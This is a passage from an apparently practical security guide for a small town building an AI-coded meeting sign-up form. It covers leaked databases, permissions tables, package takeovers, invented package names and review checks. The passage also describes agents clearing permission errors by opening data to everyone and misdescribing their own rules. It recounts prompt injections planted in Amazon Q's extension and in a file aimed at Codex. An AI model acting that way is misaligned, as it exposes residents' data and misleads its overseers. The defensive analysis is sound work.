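The repair is more instructive than the flaw. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook's maintainer responded quickly:

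| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:29 | The maintainer closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | The maintainer closes the tables of messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit any post |
| 00:44 | The maintainer blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | The maintainer closes the remaining tables |

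The database was open by default, and the maintainer was closing its tables one at a time, so any table that nobody remembered stayed open. The first two repairs restricted reading but not writing. Wiz had changed a post to show that writing was still possible, and it could not change the post back after the third repair blocked writing.

Wiz considers the ability to alter records a far greater risk than a leak. This is often true for public websites. Moltbook's posts were already public, so nobody lost privacy when strangers could edit them, but readers could no longer trust the posts. A stranger who could edit Aldermere's speakers' list might remove everyone who had signed up to oppose a rezoning, and the clerk would have no reason to suspect anything until those people turned up to speak.

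### A login check that worked backwards

In early 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that had drawn more than 100,000 views in Lovable's showcase. According to The Daily Perspective's *The App That Looked Fine and Wasn't* (2026), the app exposed 18,697 user records, including those of schoolchildren and students at US universities.

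SC Media reports that this application's access check worked backwards, blocking people who had logged in and admitting those who hadn't. A stranger could view all user data, delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails, according to TechRadar. Someone who tested the function only while logged out would have seen it work.

All of these numbers come from Khan, and no regulator appears to have confirmed them. Lovable featured the application in its showcase, which is evidence that AI wrote much of it, but it's unclear whether the tool or a person wrote the faulty check. AI-written code is therefore a suspected cause. SC Media reports that Lovable considers users responsible for dealing with security problems before they publish.

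The case gives towns a reason not to let an agent write a login system. A single reversed condition, a small mistake that any programmer might make, exposed everything the application stored.

### Applications that anyone could open

RedAccess, an Israeli security company, reported in May 2026 that it had found many business applications open to the public on Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. News outlets gave different counts. Axios reported 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", about 5,000 of them with sensitive corporate data. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site summarizing a WIRED investigation, reported more than 5,000 applications with almost no security, close to 2,000 of which seemed to expose private data.

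According to The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), RedAccess counted 380,000 public assets, thought roughly 5,000 looked corporate, and found sensitive data in more than 2,000 of those. The article reads like an advertisement for RedAccess's report, but this sequence of figures makes sense. Axios therefore probably applied "sensitive" to the wrong group, and 2,000 is the better figure for applications that seemed to leak data.

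The 2,000 are about 0.5 percent of the 380,000, but this figure doesn't measure the share of vibe-coded applications that leak. Many of the 380,000 were presumably ordinary websites meant to be public. RedAccess also looked only at addresses belonging to the four platforms, not at applications moved to their owners' domains.

The exposed material included records that a public body might hold. Axios lists examples from RedAccess: a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations, conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children, and a school's lesson recordings and student data. Axios itself verified others, including a British company's unredacted customer service conversations and a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

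The platforms didn't deny that the applications were accessible but objected to the conclusion. Replit's chief executive said that public applications are supposed to be reachable and that users can change the setting with one click. Lovable and Base44 complained that RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Base44's parent company, Wix, added that people can easily fabricate an application that seems to hold real data, and that two of the examples looked like tests.

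WIRED's reporters couldn't be certain that the data they saw was real or as sensitive as it appeared, PPC Land notes. RedAccess says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed that data had been exposed. So at least some of the leaks were probably real, but nobody outside the company has established how many of the 2,000 were. RedAccess sells protection against this kind of problem, another reason to treat its total as an estimate.

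The two sides also disagree about how the applications became public. RedAccess says some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Wix says Base44 users have to turn the access controls off deliberately. Both accounts could be true, since the platforms differ.

Replit is right that a public page isn't a breach in itself, but people can choose a setting without understanding it, as Lovable's experience shows. Until May 2025, anyone could see a "public" Lovable project's code and the user's whole conversation with the AI. Lovable later acknowledged, in a statement that The Stack quotes, that many users had thought "public" meant only that others could see the finished application. A clerk who had pasted a resident's complaint into the chat could have published it without knowing.

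Search engines list many of these applications, so a stranger can come across one by accident. Some people overlook this and assume that nobody will find an application if they don't share its address. Aldermere's staff page therefore needs a login even if no other page links to it.

### The Singapore mailing

The program behind the Bee Cheng Hiang leak showed customers each other's email addresses, which they had no right to see, although no database was left open. According to the regulator's account, as Chee reports it, the mailing went out on April 25, 2026, and was the first time the company had used an AI tool in its operations. The faulty program differed from the correct one in the position of a couple of brackets.

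A manager with no programming experience would be unlikely to have noticed those brackets, but anyone who opened the test message could have seen the other addresses at the top. The regulator also criticized the company for relying on one employee, with no supervisor to check the work and no policy on AI tools. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the addresses, and in September it accepted the company's formal promise to improve.

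The company now has at least two employees check every bulk email. It has also promised an independent technical review of AI-written code that handles personal data, tests with dummy accounts, and an automatic block on mass mailings that put several addresses in one field. A town could adopt every measure except the technical review at almost no cost.

Aldermere's form sends confirmation emails, so the same mistake could happen there. Testing with the 50 invented residents wouldn't reveal it, because nobody can receive mail at their example.com addresses. The analyst therefore signs up once with each of two mailboxes the town controls, opens both messages and checks that each shows only one recipient.

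### Who logs in, and what a login proves

The form's staff pages can use the accounts that Aldermere's clerks already have for the town's office software. The software company then handles passwords, lockouts and the codes sent to people's phones. When an employee leaves and the IT generalist closes the account, the employee also loses access to the staff pages.

An established login service only identifies the user. Lifeguards at the town pool also have town accounts, but they shouldn't be able to read speakers' phone numbers. The form needs a list of the people who may open the staff pages, and it must block everyone else, even if they have logged in correctly.

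A chatbot application called Chat & Ask AI exposed its users' messages because it let any "authenticated" user reach the stored data. 404 Media reports that the application used Firebase, Google's service for building and running apps, in a configuration that made it easy for anybody to become such a user. An independent researcher reported having access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, some of whom had asked about suicide. No one has shown that AI-written code caused the exposure.

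### Starting with everything closed

*Deny by default* means nobody can read or change anything until a rule allows it. A team that starts this way only has to open what somebody needs, instead of having to find every open table as Moltbook's maintainer did. For a database like Lovable's, Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* recommends turning on row-level security, adding a rule that lets each user see only their own rows, and then removing all direct access to the tables for people who haven't logged in. The company calls such rules "brittle" and says owners must test them.

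For a small team, the main advantage of denying access by default is that mistakes become visible. If the analyst forgets a rule in a closed database, a clerk can't see the speakers' list and complains within the hour. In an open database, a forgotten rule might go unnoticed until a stranger publishes the list.

Under closed rules, an agent may hit a "permission denied" error and clear it by giving everyone access. The page then works, so the analyst may not notice that the data is exposed. Whenever an agent says it has fixed a permission problem, the analyst should ask which rule it changed and who can now do what.

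### Checking permissions on the server

Hiding a page's "delete" button from residents doesn't protect the data, because people can send requests without using the page. Something the visitor doesn't control has to check every request. That can be the row rules in the database, a program on the town's server, or both.

For Aldermere, a small server program and row rules are both worth having. The resident's browser sends the sign-up to the program, and only the program can contact the database. If the agent leaves a check out of the program, the row rules may still stop the request. Palmer also recommends separating the page from the server to give an application more than one layer of defense.

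The extra layer protects much less if the server program uses the secret key that ignores row rules. Agents may well choose that key because it makes everything work. One forgotten check in the program would then expose the whole table. The town should therefore give the program a database account with limited rights.

This is an example of *least privilege*, the principle that each person and program gets only the access needed for its job. The part of Aldermere's form that residents use needs to add entries but never to read them, because it can build the thank-you page from what the resident has just typed. The part that sends confirmations needs the email address but not the phone number. By contrast, some of the applications that RedAccess found would have let a visitor become an administrator and remove the real administrators.

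### Collecting less and deleting sooner

The first version of the form had a field for a home address because the paper sheet always had one. When the analyst asks what the addresses are for, the clerk explains that the council only wants to know whether a speaker lives in Aldermere. A yes-or-no box is enough for that, and the town then has no addresses from the form to leak, even if every rule in the database fails.

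The decision about the phone number is harder. The clerk uses it when a meeting moves at short notice, and some residents rarely read email, so the form keeps it as an optional field.

Suppose 15 people sign up for each of two meetings a month. After a year, the form would hold 360 entries. If a nightly cleanup deleted entries 30 days after the meeting, the form would hold about 45 at any time, and a thief would get an eighth as many. The leaked CitySourced database held ten years of records.

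Before choosing 30 days, the clerk has to check the state's public records rules, which may require the town to keep sign-up sheets for longer. If they do, the clerk can move the required records out of the form each month and into the town's ordinary archive, which isn't connected to a public web page. If the hosting service keeps backups for a year, the deleted phone numbers will also remain in them for a year.

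### The permissions table for Aldermere's form

The IT generalist and the analyst write down who may read, add, change or delete each piece of information. They list these permissions separately because Moltbook's maintainer blocked unauthorized reading but left one of the other actions open.

| Information | Read | Add | Change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's name | Clerks, council members | Anyone, through the form | Clerks | Clerks, nightly cleanup |
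| Lives in Aldermere (yes or no) | Clerks, council members | Anyone, through the form | Clerks | Clerks, nightly cleanup |
| Agenda item the speaker chose | Clerks, council members | Anyone, through the form | Clerks | Clerks, nightly cleanup |
| Place in the running order | Clerks, council members | Clerks | Clerks | Clerks, nightly cleanup |
| Email address | Clerks, confirmation program | Anyone, through the form | Clerks | Clerks, nightly cleanup |
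| Phone number (optional) | Clerks | Anyone, through the form | Clerks | Clerks, nightly cleanup |
| Menu of agenda items | Anyone | Clerks | Clerks | Clerks |
| List of staff and council members with access | The two administrators | The two administrators | The two administrators | The two administrators |

If a cell doesn't name someone, that person has no access. Residents have no accounts, so they call the clerk to correct or cancel a sign-up. This is slightly inconvenient, but the town doesn't have to store several hundred residents' logins or write rules to keep residents out of each other's entries.

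Council members can see speakers' names but not their email addresses or phone numbers. Row rules can't enforce this on their own, because they allow or block access to a whole row, and a row with the speaker's name would also contain the contact details. The simplest solution is to keep the contact details in a second table that council members can't open.

Because the public can add entries, a prankster could put 500 invented speakers on Aldermere's list the night before a contentious vote. Moltbook had the same weakness. It set no limit on registrations, so one person could create millions of agents. Aldermere's form therefore accepts only a few sign-ups an hour from the same internet connection. The limit has to be high enough for a family or several people using the library's computers to sign up.

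The table leaves out access through the hosting account, which lets both employees open the live database regardless of the form's own rules. They agree to do so only for repairs, and the hosting service records each login.

The analyst then turns the table into short instructions about what must never happen, such as "a council member must never receive a phone number" and "nobody who isn't logged in may read, change or delete an entry." The agent writes the rules from these instructions. The IT generalist then asks the agent to list every rule in plain English and compares the list with the table, cell by cell. An agent can describe its own rules wrongly, so this comparison finds misunderstandings but doesn't prove that the rules work.

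### Three signs that the rules are missing

A clerk or volunteer can check their own system for these signs without reading any code:

1. *The database's control panel shows a table without rules, or with a rule that lets everyone in.* Many panels show whether row rules are on for each table. A table of residents' details should never have a reading rule that applies to "everyone", "public" or "anon" (short for anonymous). It isn't enough to see that some rule exists, which is all that Lovable's first scanner checked.
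2. *A staff page opens for someone who isn't logged in.* The clerk copies the address of the speakers' list, opens a private browser window, where no login carries over, and pastes it in. The window should show a login page. The clerk should do the same with links that download a spreadsheet, because an agent may protect the page and forget the file.
3. *A new account gets in without anyone's approval.* If the staff login page offers to create an account, the analyst tries it with a personal email address. An account that nobody has approved should reach nothing. If it opens the speakers' list, the form is treating every login as permission.

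A system can have faulty rules without showing any of these signs, so the review before launch includes a test with two accounts. But any one of the signs is reason enough to act. If the form is already live, Aldermere should switch it off and put out the paper sheet while the analyst fixes the problem. For the Lovable flaw, SentinelOne similarly advises restricting public access until the controls are in place and checking the tables for signs that somebody has already read or changed them.

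## Checking outside packages and coding tools

Aldermere's permissions table covers what people may do with the form's data. But most of the form's code comes from packages that neither the analyst nor the agent wrote. That code usually runs with the same access as the rest of the program, so a package meant only to draw icons can read the database password if the form can.

### How a short program comes to rely on hundreds of packages

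Packages use other packages. Suppose the form needs 8 packages, each of those needs 5 more, and each of those needs another 5. The form then relies on 8 + 40 + 200 = 248 packages, although the project's own list shows only the first 8. Programmers call those 8 *direct dependencies* and the other 240 *indirect dependencies*. Real packages often share dependencies, which lowers the total, but many chains are longer than three steps.

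Many project templates include ESLint, a tool that looks for mistakes in JavaScript code. ESLint has relied on a package called file-entry-cache, which relies on flat-cache, which relies on keyv, a small package for storing data. Many people who have keyv installed have probably never heard of it. A Russian news report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), says that 1,703 other packages use keyv.

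Some packages also come with an *install script*, a small program that can run automatically during installation. Installing a malicious package can therefore be enough to expose the secrets on that computer.

A programmer who needs a package normally looks up a few and compares them. An agent that is asked for a calendar can choose a package, install it and build on it within a minute, and the analyst sees only the calendar. Agents don't often add packages to established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3 percent of agents' proposed changes. But the few changes that started a new project brought in many packages at once. Aldermere's form is a new project, so the agent will choose most of its packages in the first few days, while the staff are mainly checking whether the page works.

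Packages and tools can cause security problems in four ways, each with its own remedy. A package may be outdated, a stranger may have taken over a genuine package, a model may have invented a package's name, or somebody may have tampered with the coding tool or given it misleading input.

### Outdated packages

A model learns version numbers from its training data, so it may choose a release that is long out of date. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems, and ran each task three times. Each task described a feature without mentioning packages. In runs that used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 39 percent of the time.

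More than half of these cases came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a project. Both agents wrote an old version from memory every time they used it. Without GitHub Actions, the rates drop to 10 and 22 percent. Neither agent chose an outdated package from npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, although the npm result is based on only 17 runs.

The agents did well with npm and PyPI mainly because they used install commands, which look up the newest release. An agent that types a version number into the project's dependency list relies on memory instead. Aldermere can give the agent a standing instruction to add packages only with the install command.

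Choosing a package version with a known flaw is a more serious problem than choosing an outdated one, which may not be vulnerable. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they picked a version with an already public flaw 2.46 percent of the time, compared with 1.64 percent for people. In 87 percent of the cases where agents picked a flawed version, a fixed one already existed.

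The agents' bad choices were also harder to undo. About 37 percent of them could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, which often breaks other code, compared with 13 percent of people's. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and the people had similar tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Either way, the rate of bad choices is low for a single package, but they add up over a few hundred.

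### Genuine packages that strangers took over

In a *takeover*, an attacker gets into the account of someone who maintains a genuine package and publishes a malicious new version. People who already use the package may then install that version as a routine update.

EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* describes research by Databricks, a data company, on about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 through October 2026. About 7 percent were genuine packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99 percent of the downloads. Databricks recorded each package's monthly downloads when it scanned it, so the figure probably shows how popular the packages were rather than how many people received malicious code. It still suggests a town should worry more about takeovers than about obscure malicious packages.

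Three incidents show how quickly takeovers can spread:

- *Nx, August 2025.* An attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing software with about four million downloads a week. They stole secrets from the computers that installed them, and tried to use any AI coding tools they found there to help with the search. npm removed them after about five hours, and the maintainers replaced their publishing keys and tightened their publishing process.
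- *Shai-Hulud, September 2025.* This was a *worm*, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It used each victim's stolen keys to publish infected versions of that victim's own packages and reached more than 500 packages. A second wave followed in November. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and tightened the rules for publishing. In December, npm canceled its old long-lived publishing keys.
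- *ChainDrop, August 2026.* This worm, from the same family, appears to be the largest takeover of 2026. It began on August 4 with keyv and related packages. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages, while CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* also gives a count of at least 868 from the security company Aikido.

The two billion monthly installs in the title of Muncaster's (2026) *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* are the packages' ordinary downloads, not infections. Microsoft advised victims to treat their computers as compromised, replace their secrets from a clean computer and rebuild the affected systems. A Semgrep employee told Muncaster that the advice applies even to people who installed an infected package and never used it.

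Nobody has shown that AI-written code caused any of these takeovers. Everyone who installed an infected version was at risk, including experienced programmers who wrote all their own code. ChainDrop posed a particular risk to users of coding agents because it could add itself to the Claude Code and Visual Studio Code settings in a victim's projects. Using either tool in those projects later could start ChainDrop again.

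Packages from well-known publishers can also be unsafe. In June 2026, attackers took over at least 32 packages published by the software company Red Hat through an employee's GitHub account, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker publishes malicious code under the invented name, anyone who later follows the same recommendation will install it. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

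In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7 percent didn't exist. That figure is the best known, and it is a share of the package names, though people often repeat it as "20 percent of code samples". The researchers got many of the names by asking each model which packages its code would need.

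The rate also varied widely between models. The 13 open-weight models invented 21.7 percent of names on average. The three commercial models averaged 5.2 percent, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59 percent. So even in 2024, the 20 percent figure was too high for the commercial tools that most beginners used.

More worrying, the invented names often recurred, which lets an attacker prepare for them. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43 percent of the requests and never for 39 percent.

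Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026, collecting 199,840 answers from five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package names they gave, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of their answers contained at least one invented name. The open-weight model, DeepSeek, was no longer much worse than the others. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of up to 6.1 percent, which Churilov corrected in November after checking every name against the live registries.

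The best models have therefore hardly improved on GPT-4 Turbo's rate, although the two studies collected names somewhat differently. For JavaScript, which Aldermere's form uses, only about 0.6 to 1.1 percent of answers contained an invented name. Churilov tested models that answered from memory, but an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another. The remaining danger is that somebody has since registered the invented name.

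Of 2,282 package names invented by AI models, people registered only 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If about 1 in 100 JavaScript answers contains an invented name and about 1 in 100 such names gets registered, roughly 1 answer in 10,000 would point to a package that somebody had registered in those six months. The true risk could be higher, because attackers would choose the names that models repeat most, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

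Small models still invent package names much more often than large ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight small models invented about a quarter of the Python package names they gave. A town that runs a small free model on its own computer to keep data private can expect more invented names.

Users can also introduce the error themselves. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models for help with a package that didn't exist, and 16 went along with it. One supplied an install command, examples and even a security tip. If Aldermere's analyst half-remembers a package name from a conference, an agent's confident instructions don't prove that the package is real. Even a package listed in the registry may be unsafe, since an attacker may have put it there.

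### Tampered and misled coding tools

A coding tool can read the project and often run commands, so an attacker who controls the tool doesn't need a malicious package.

In July 2025, an outsider got an instruction into an official release of Amazon Q's add-on for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The instruction was for the AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. The add-on had nearly a million installations. Amazon replaced the release and said that a mistake in the added code had kept the instruction from working and that no customer lost anything. Nobody has shown that AI-written code let the outsider in. Anyone who installed that release was exposed, whether or not they ever published code the tool wrote.

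In a similar case, *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available on Cursor's own extension marketplace for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026. It affected people who installed or updated the extension from that marketplace on Windows or macOS. An Anthropic employee said that the company's official channels had only clean versions. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes code that gathered information about the computer and tried to give the attacker access to it. Here too, users were exposed because they used the tool, not because AI had written flawed code.

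An attacker can also mislead the agent without tampering with the tool. The same report on the Cursor case describes a text file, found in a Downloads folder, with instructions meant to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Agents can't always distinguish their user's instructions from those a stranger wrote in a file.

### Seven defenses, in order of benefit per hour

Nobody has measured how much security each defense adds per hour of work. The order below is a judgment about what suits a team of two, and the times are rough estimates.

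| Defense | Time needed | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer packages | An hour | All package problems | The agent may write something worse instead |
| Fixed versions | Ten minutes | Takeovers | Old flaws stay until somebody updates |
| A waiting period | Ten minutes | Takeovers | Delays urgent fixes |
| Blocked install scripts | Five minutes | Takeovers | Malicious code can run later instead |
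| Automatic alerts | Fifteen minutes, then a few a week | Outdated packages | Cover only problems that somebody has reported |
| An approved list | An hour, then ten minutes per package | Invented names | Someone has to keep it up |
| Limited rights for the agent | Half an hour | Damage from any of the four problems | More interruptions |

Using fewer packages comes first because a package that isn't installed never needs an update or an investigation. An agent can often do a small job, such as formatting a date, with features built into the programming language. But the town shouldn't have the agent write a replacement for a package that handles logins or encrypts data, because specialists have usually tested widely used security packages for years.

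With *fixed versions*, every installation gets the same releases. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that agents set some version limit for 75 percent of new dependencies. But a limit such as "2.1 or newer" would also allow a malicious version 2.2 released later. A *lock file* prevents this by listing the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. npm creates one automatically, but the team has to save it with the code. The command "npm ci" then installs exactly what the file lists.

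A waiting period, also called a cooldown, makes the package manager ignore releases until they reach a certain age. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) explains that several package managers added this feature in 2025 and 2026 specifically to keep out malicious updates. The malicious Nx versions were available for about five hours and the tampered Cursor extension for about 11, so waiting even a day would have avoided both, and waiting a week allows time to catch malicious releases that take longer to discover.

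A town of 20,000 people can wait to install new releases without making malicious ones noticeably harder to find. Critics of cooldowns sometimes ask who would find them if everyone waited. Security companies scan new releases automatically, so discovery doesn't depend only on victims, but nobody knows how well this would work if almost everyone waited.

Waiting doesn't help with malware that stays hidden longer than the waiting period. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023 but researchers didn't describe until October 2026.

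*Blocking install scripts* stops a package from running code during installation. In the Databricks study, attackers had added or changed such scripts in 78 percent of the genuine packages they took over. npm 12 now blocks the scripts unless the user allows them. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) dates version 12's release to July 8, 2026. The team only needs to check that it has this version and that the agent hasn't allowed all scripts just to get past an error. Attackers can still adapt, as in a July 2026 takeover that Microsoft (2026) reported, where the malicious code ran when a program used the package, not during installation.

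*Automatic alerts* compare the project's packages with published security notices. GitHub's free tool, Dependabot, can do this and propose updates. Aldermere sends the alerts to a mailbox that both employees read. An alert can appear only after somebody publishes a notice, and eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that some malicious packages had no notice.

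*An approved list* contains the packages that the agent may add without a new discussion. It comes late in the order because somebody has to investigate each package, but it's the best protection against invented names. It doesn't protect against a takeover, which can make an approved package malicious in its next release.

*Limited rights* reduce the damage when the other defenses fail. Aldermere's agent already has to ask before it runs commands and never receives the live database password. The team can also restrict it to the project folder, so that it won't read a stranger's file in Downloads. A tampered tool may ignore its own restrictions, so a separate user account on the analyst's computer, with no access to the town's other files, gives stronger protection because the operating system enforces the limits.

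The same habits apply to coding tools. The team should install the agent and its extensions only from the sources their makers name, keep few extensions, and turn off automatic extension updates so that it can wait a week after release before installing new versions.

### When to wait and when to patch

A waiting period protects against a malicious new release, but it also delays fixes for known flaws. If a package maker fixes a serious flaw and Aldermere waits a week to install the update, attackers have that week to exploit a publicly known flaw.

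Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks an agent from choosing anything but the latest release and gives it the version to use. This corrected 93 percent of Opus's outdated choices and 96 percent of DeepSeek's. But the latest release of keyv was malicious on the day of the ChainDrop takeover, so the tool could have steered an agent toward it. Sharma and colleagues point out, though, that waiting periods leave projects on old versions for longer.

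According to the blogger Robert, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has had a 24-hour waiting period on by default since April 2026, while npm added one in February but leaves it off by default.

A small team can resolve the conflict by handling routine updates and security fixes separately. Routine updates wait seven days, and the team installs them together once a month. A security fix can skip the wait if it meets three conditions:

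1. A public security notice, from the package's maintainers or GitHub's database of flaws, names both the flaw and the version that repairs it. A small change in the version number isn't enough, since ChainDrop's malicious releases looked like ordinary minor fixes.
2. The live form uses the affected package. A flaw in a tool that only the analyst runs, such as ESLint, can usually wait.
3. The update changes only that package and whatever the new version strictly needs. The analyst can ask the agent to list every changed line in the lock file. If 60 packages change, the agent has probably updated everything at once.

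The tools support this approach. npm lets users exempt a named package from the waiting period, and it warns them when the wait is blocking a security fix. Dependabot applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to security updates.

Sometimes installing a repair immediately and waiting both look bad, for example when the flaw is dangerous and the repair is only an hour old. Aldermere can then switch off the form, put out the paper sheet and install the repair the next day, once other people have had time to examine it. A bank or a hospital often can't do this. The option also works only if the town controls whatever contains the flaw. During the October emergency in the PHP language, for example, Fairfax had to wait for its vendor.

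### Aldermere's list, from first install to approval

Installing the template for the first time puts 312 packages on the analyst's computer, including 7 direct packages. During the first week, the agent asks to install 5 more. The analyst holds these requests until Friday, when the two employees go through the 7 direct packages and the 5 requested ones in about an hour.

They ask the same questions about each package. What does the form need it for? Could the language or the template already do this? Who publishes it, and does the publisher's own website link to this exact name? When did it first appear, and has anyone updated it in the past year? They look up the answers on the registry page and the publisher's site, because the agent might wrongly confirm that a package exists.

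| Purpose | Source | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web framework (3 packages) | Template | Keep | The whole form runs on it |
| Database connection | Template | Keep | The database company publishes it |
| Checking what residents type | Template | Keep | It protects the form, and many projects use it |
| ESLint | Template | Keep for development only | The live form doesn't need it |
| Visitor statistics | Template | Remove | It would send data about residents to another company |
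| Confirmation emails | Agent's request | Approve | The town's email service publishes it |
| Date formatting | Agent's request | Refuse | The language can do this |
| Icons | Agent's request | Refuse | The form uses two, which can be image files |
| Spreadsheet export | Agent's request | Refuse | The clerk can print the list from the page |
| Phone number formatting | Agent's request | Refuse | The name first appeared five weeks ago, with no link to its source code |

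The phone number package might be an honest beginner's work, or a stranger might have registered a name that models tend to invent. The employees don't need to find out which, because the clerk can read a phone number however the resident typed it.

Seven direct packages remain, and the total falls to 298. The analyst saves the lock file, sets the waiting period to seven days, checks that npm is at version 12 and turns on alerts. One package has an install script, but the form works without it, so the analyst keeps the script blocked.

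The approved list fits on half a page and gives the exact name, version, purpose, publisher and approval date of each of the seven packages, along with who checked it. The exact name matters because many invented names differ from a real one by only one character. A second short list covers the coding agent, the editor and its two extensions, and gives the source of each. The agent's standing instructions include one new sentence: "Use only packages on the approved list, and ask before you add or update any."

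The approved list doesn't show the other 291 packages, so the town also needs a *software inventory*, a complete record of what a program contains. Security specialists call it a software bill of materials, or SBOM. npm can generate one in a few seconds. The analyst saves a new copy whenever the form changes and keeps it outside the hosting account, so both employees can still read it if the form is offline.

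If another incident like ChainDrop is reported, the IT generalist can search the inventory for each package on the published list. Aldermere's inventory contains keyv, although nobody at the town hall chose it. The lock file gives its version, and if that isn't one of the malicious releases, the generalist only has to check that nobody has installed a newer one since.

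## Reviewing and testing with one or two people

Aldermere's permissions table and approved package list describe how the sign-up form is supposed to work, and somebody now has to check whether it works that way. The form is in Tier 2, so the reviewer can't be one of the two employees who built it. The town clerk, who will use the form before every meeting, agrees to test it. The clerk and the two employees can spare 16 hours between them.

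### Six checks in order

The automatic checks come first because they are quick and a free tool can find a password left in the code before a paid expert spends time on it. The times are rough estimates for a form of this size.

| Check | Finds | Misses | Staff time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scan | Passwords and keys in the code and its history | Secrets in emails, chats and documents | Half an hour | Either employee |
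| Dependency scan | Packages with published flaws | Flaws and malicious releases that nobody has reported | Half an hour | Either employee |
| Static analysis | Injection flaws and outdated cryptography | Most missing permissions | Two hours, mostly for sorting false alarms | The IT generalist, with an agent's help |
| Review by a second AI model | Some missing permissions and unfinished features | An unpredictable share of everything | Three hours | Someone who knows what the form should do |
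| Permission test with two ordinary accounts | Data that reaches the wrong people | Anything the testers don't try | Four hours | The clerk and the IT generalist |
| Outside expert | Wrong assumptions and combinations of small mistakes | Whatever doesn't fit into the time | Two hours, plus any fee | A professional or an experienced volunteer |

Free tools exist for the first three checks. Gitleaks looks for secrets, Trivy checks packages, and Semgrep does static analysis.

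A Tier 2 system can launch without an outside expert, but one is worth having. *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications*, by the software agency Infinum, covers three test applications written by Google's Gemini. It reports that penetration testing found flaws that the AI's own review had missed. Three applications are too few to show how often this happens.

### Why static analysis misses missing permissions

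A scanner can find an injection flaw by tracing text through the code. Suppose the clerk's page has a search box, and the program pastes whatever the clerk types into a database command. The scanner's rules identify where typed text enters a program and which commands are dangerous. The scanner follows the text from the search box to the command and raises an alert if nothing in between makes the text safe. The same rules work for every program in that language, so the scanner's maker has to write them only once.

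Code alone doesn't show who is permitted to see a record. Suppose one line of code fetches a speaker's phone number for any employee on the access list. The line is correct if the list contains only clerks, but it leaks the number if the list also contains council members. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) represents the missing information as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true if user *u* may act on record *r*. In Aldermere, permitted(clerk, phone number) is true and permitted(council member, phone number) is false. These facts come from the town's permissions table, so a scanner's maker can't know them in advance.

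Scanners have some rules about permissions, but these mostly check for common safeguards, such as a line that requires a login. A page can have that line and still show data to a logged-in user who shouldn't see it.

Duarte and colleagues tested CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 published access control flaws from 25 open-source applications. Neither tool found any of the flaws, although both had scanned the faulty code and Semgrep alone raised 6,398 alerts.

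Such flaws can do serious harm. In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview, a website that runs peer review for scientific conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers. Some people who got the data harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. Nobody has shown that AI-written code caused the flaw.

False alarms are the other weakness of static analysis. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that most tools have high false-alarm rates, and that Semgrep and CodeQL results on AI-written code often differ from experts' judgments. *Security issues in vibe coded web apps analyzed*, from Invicti, which sells security scanners, describes running several such tools on a large set of AI-built web applications and concludes that most of the reported flaws weren't real. A clean scan of Aldermere's form would be decent evidence against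 SQL injection but would show almost nothing about who can see the phone numbers.

### AI models as reviewers

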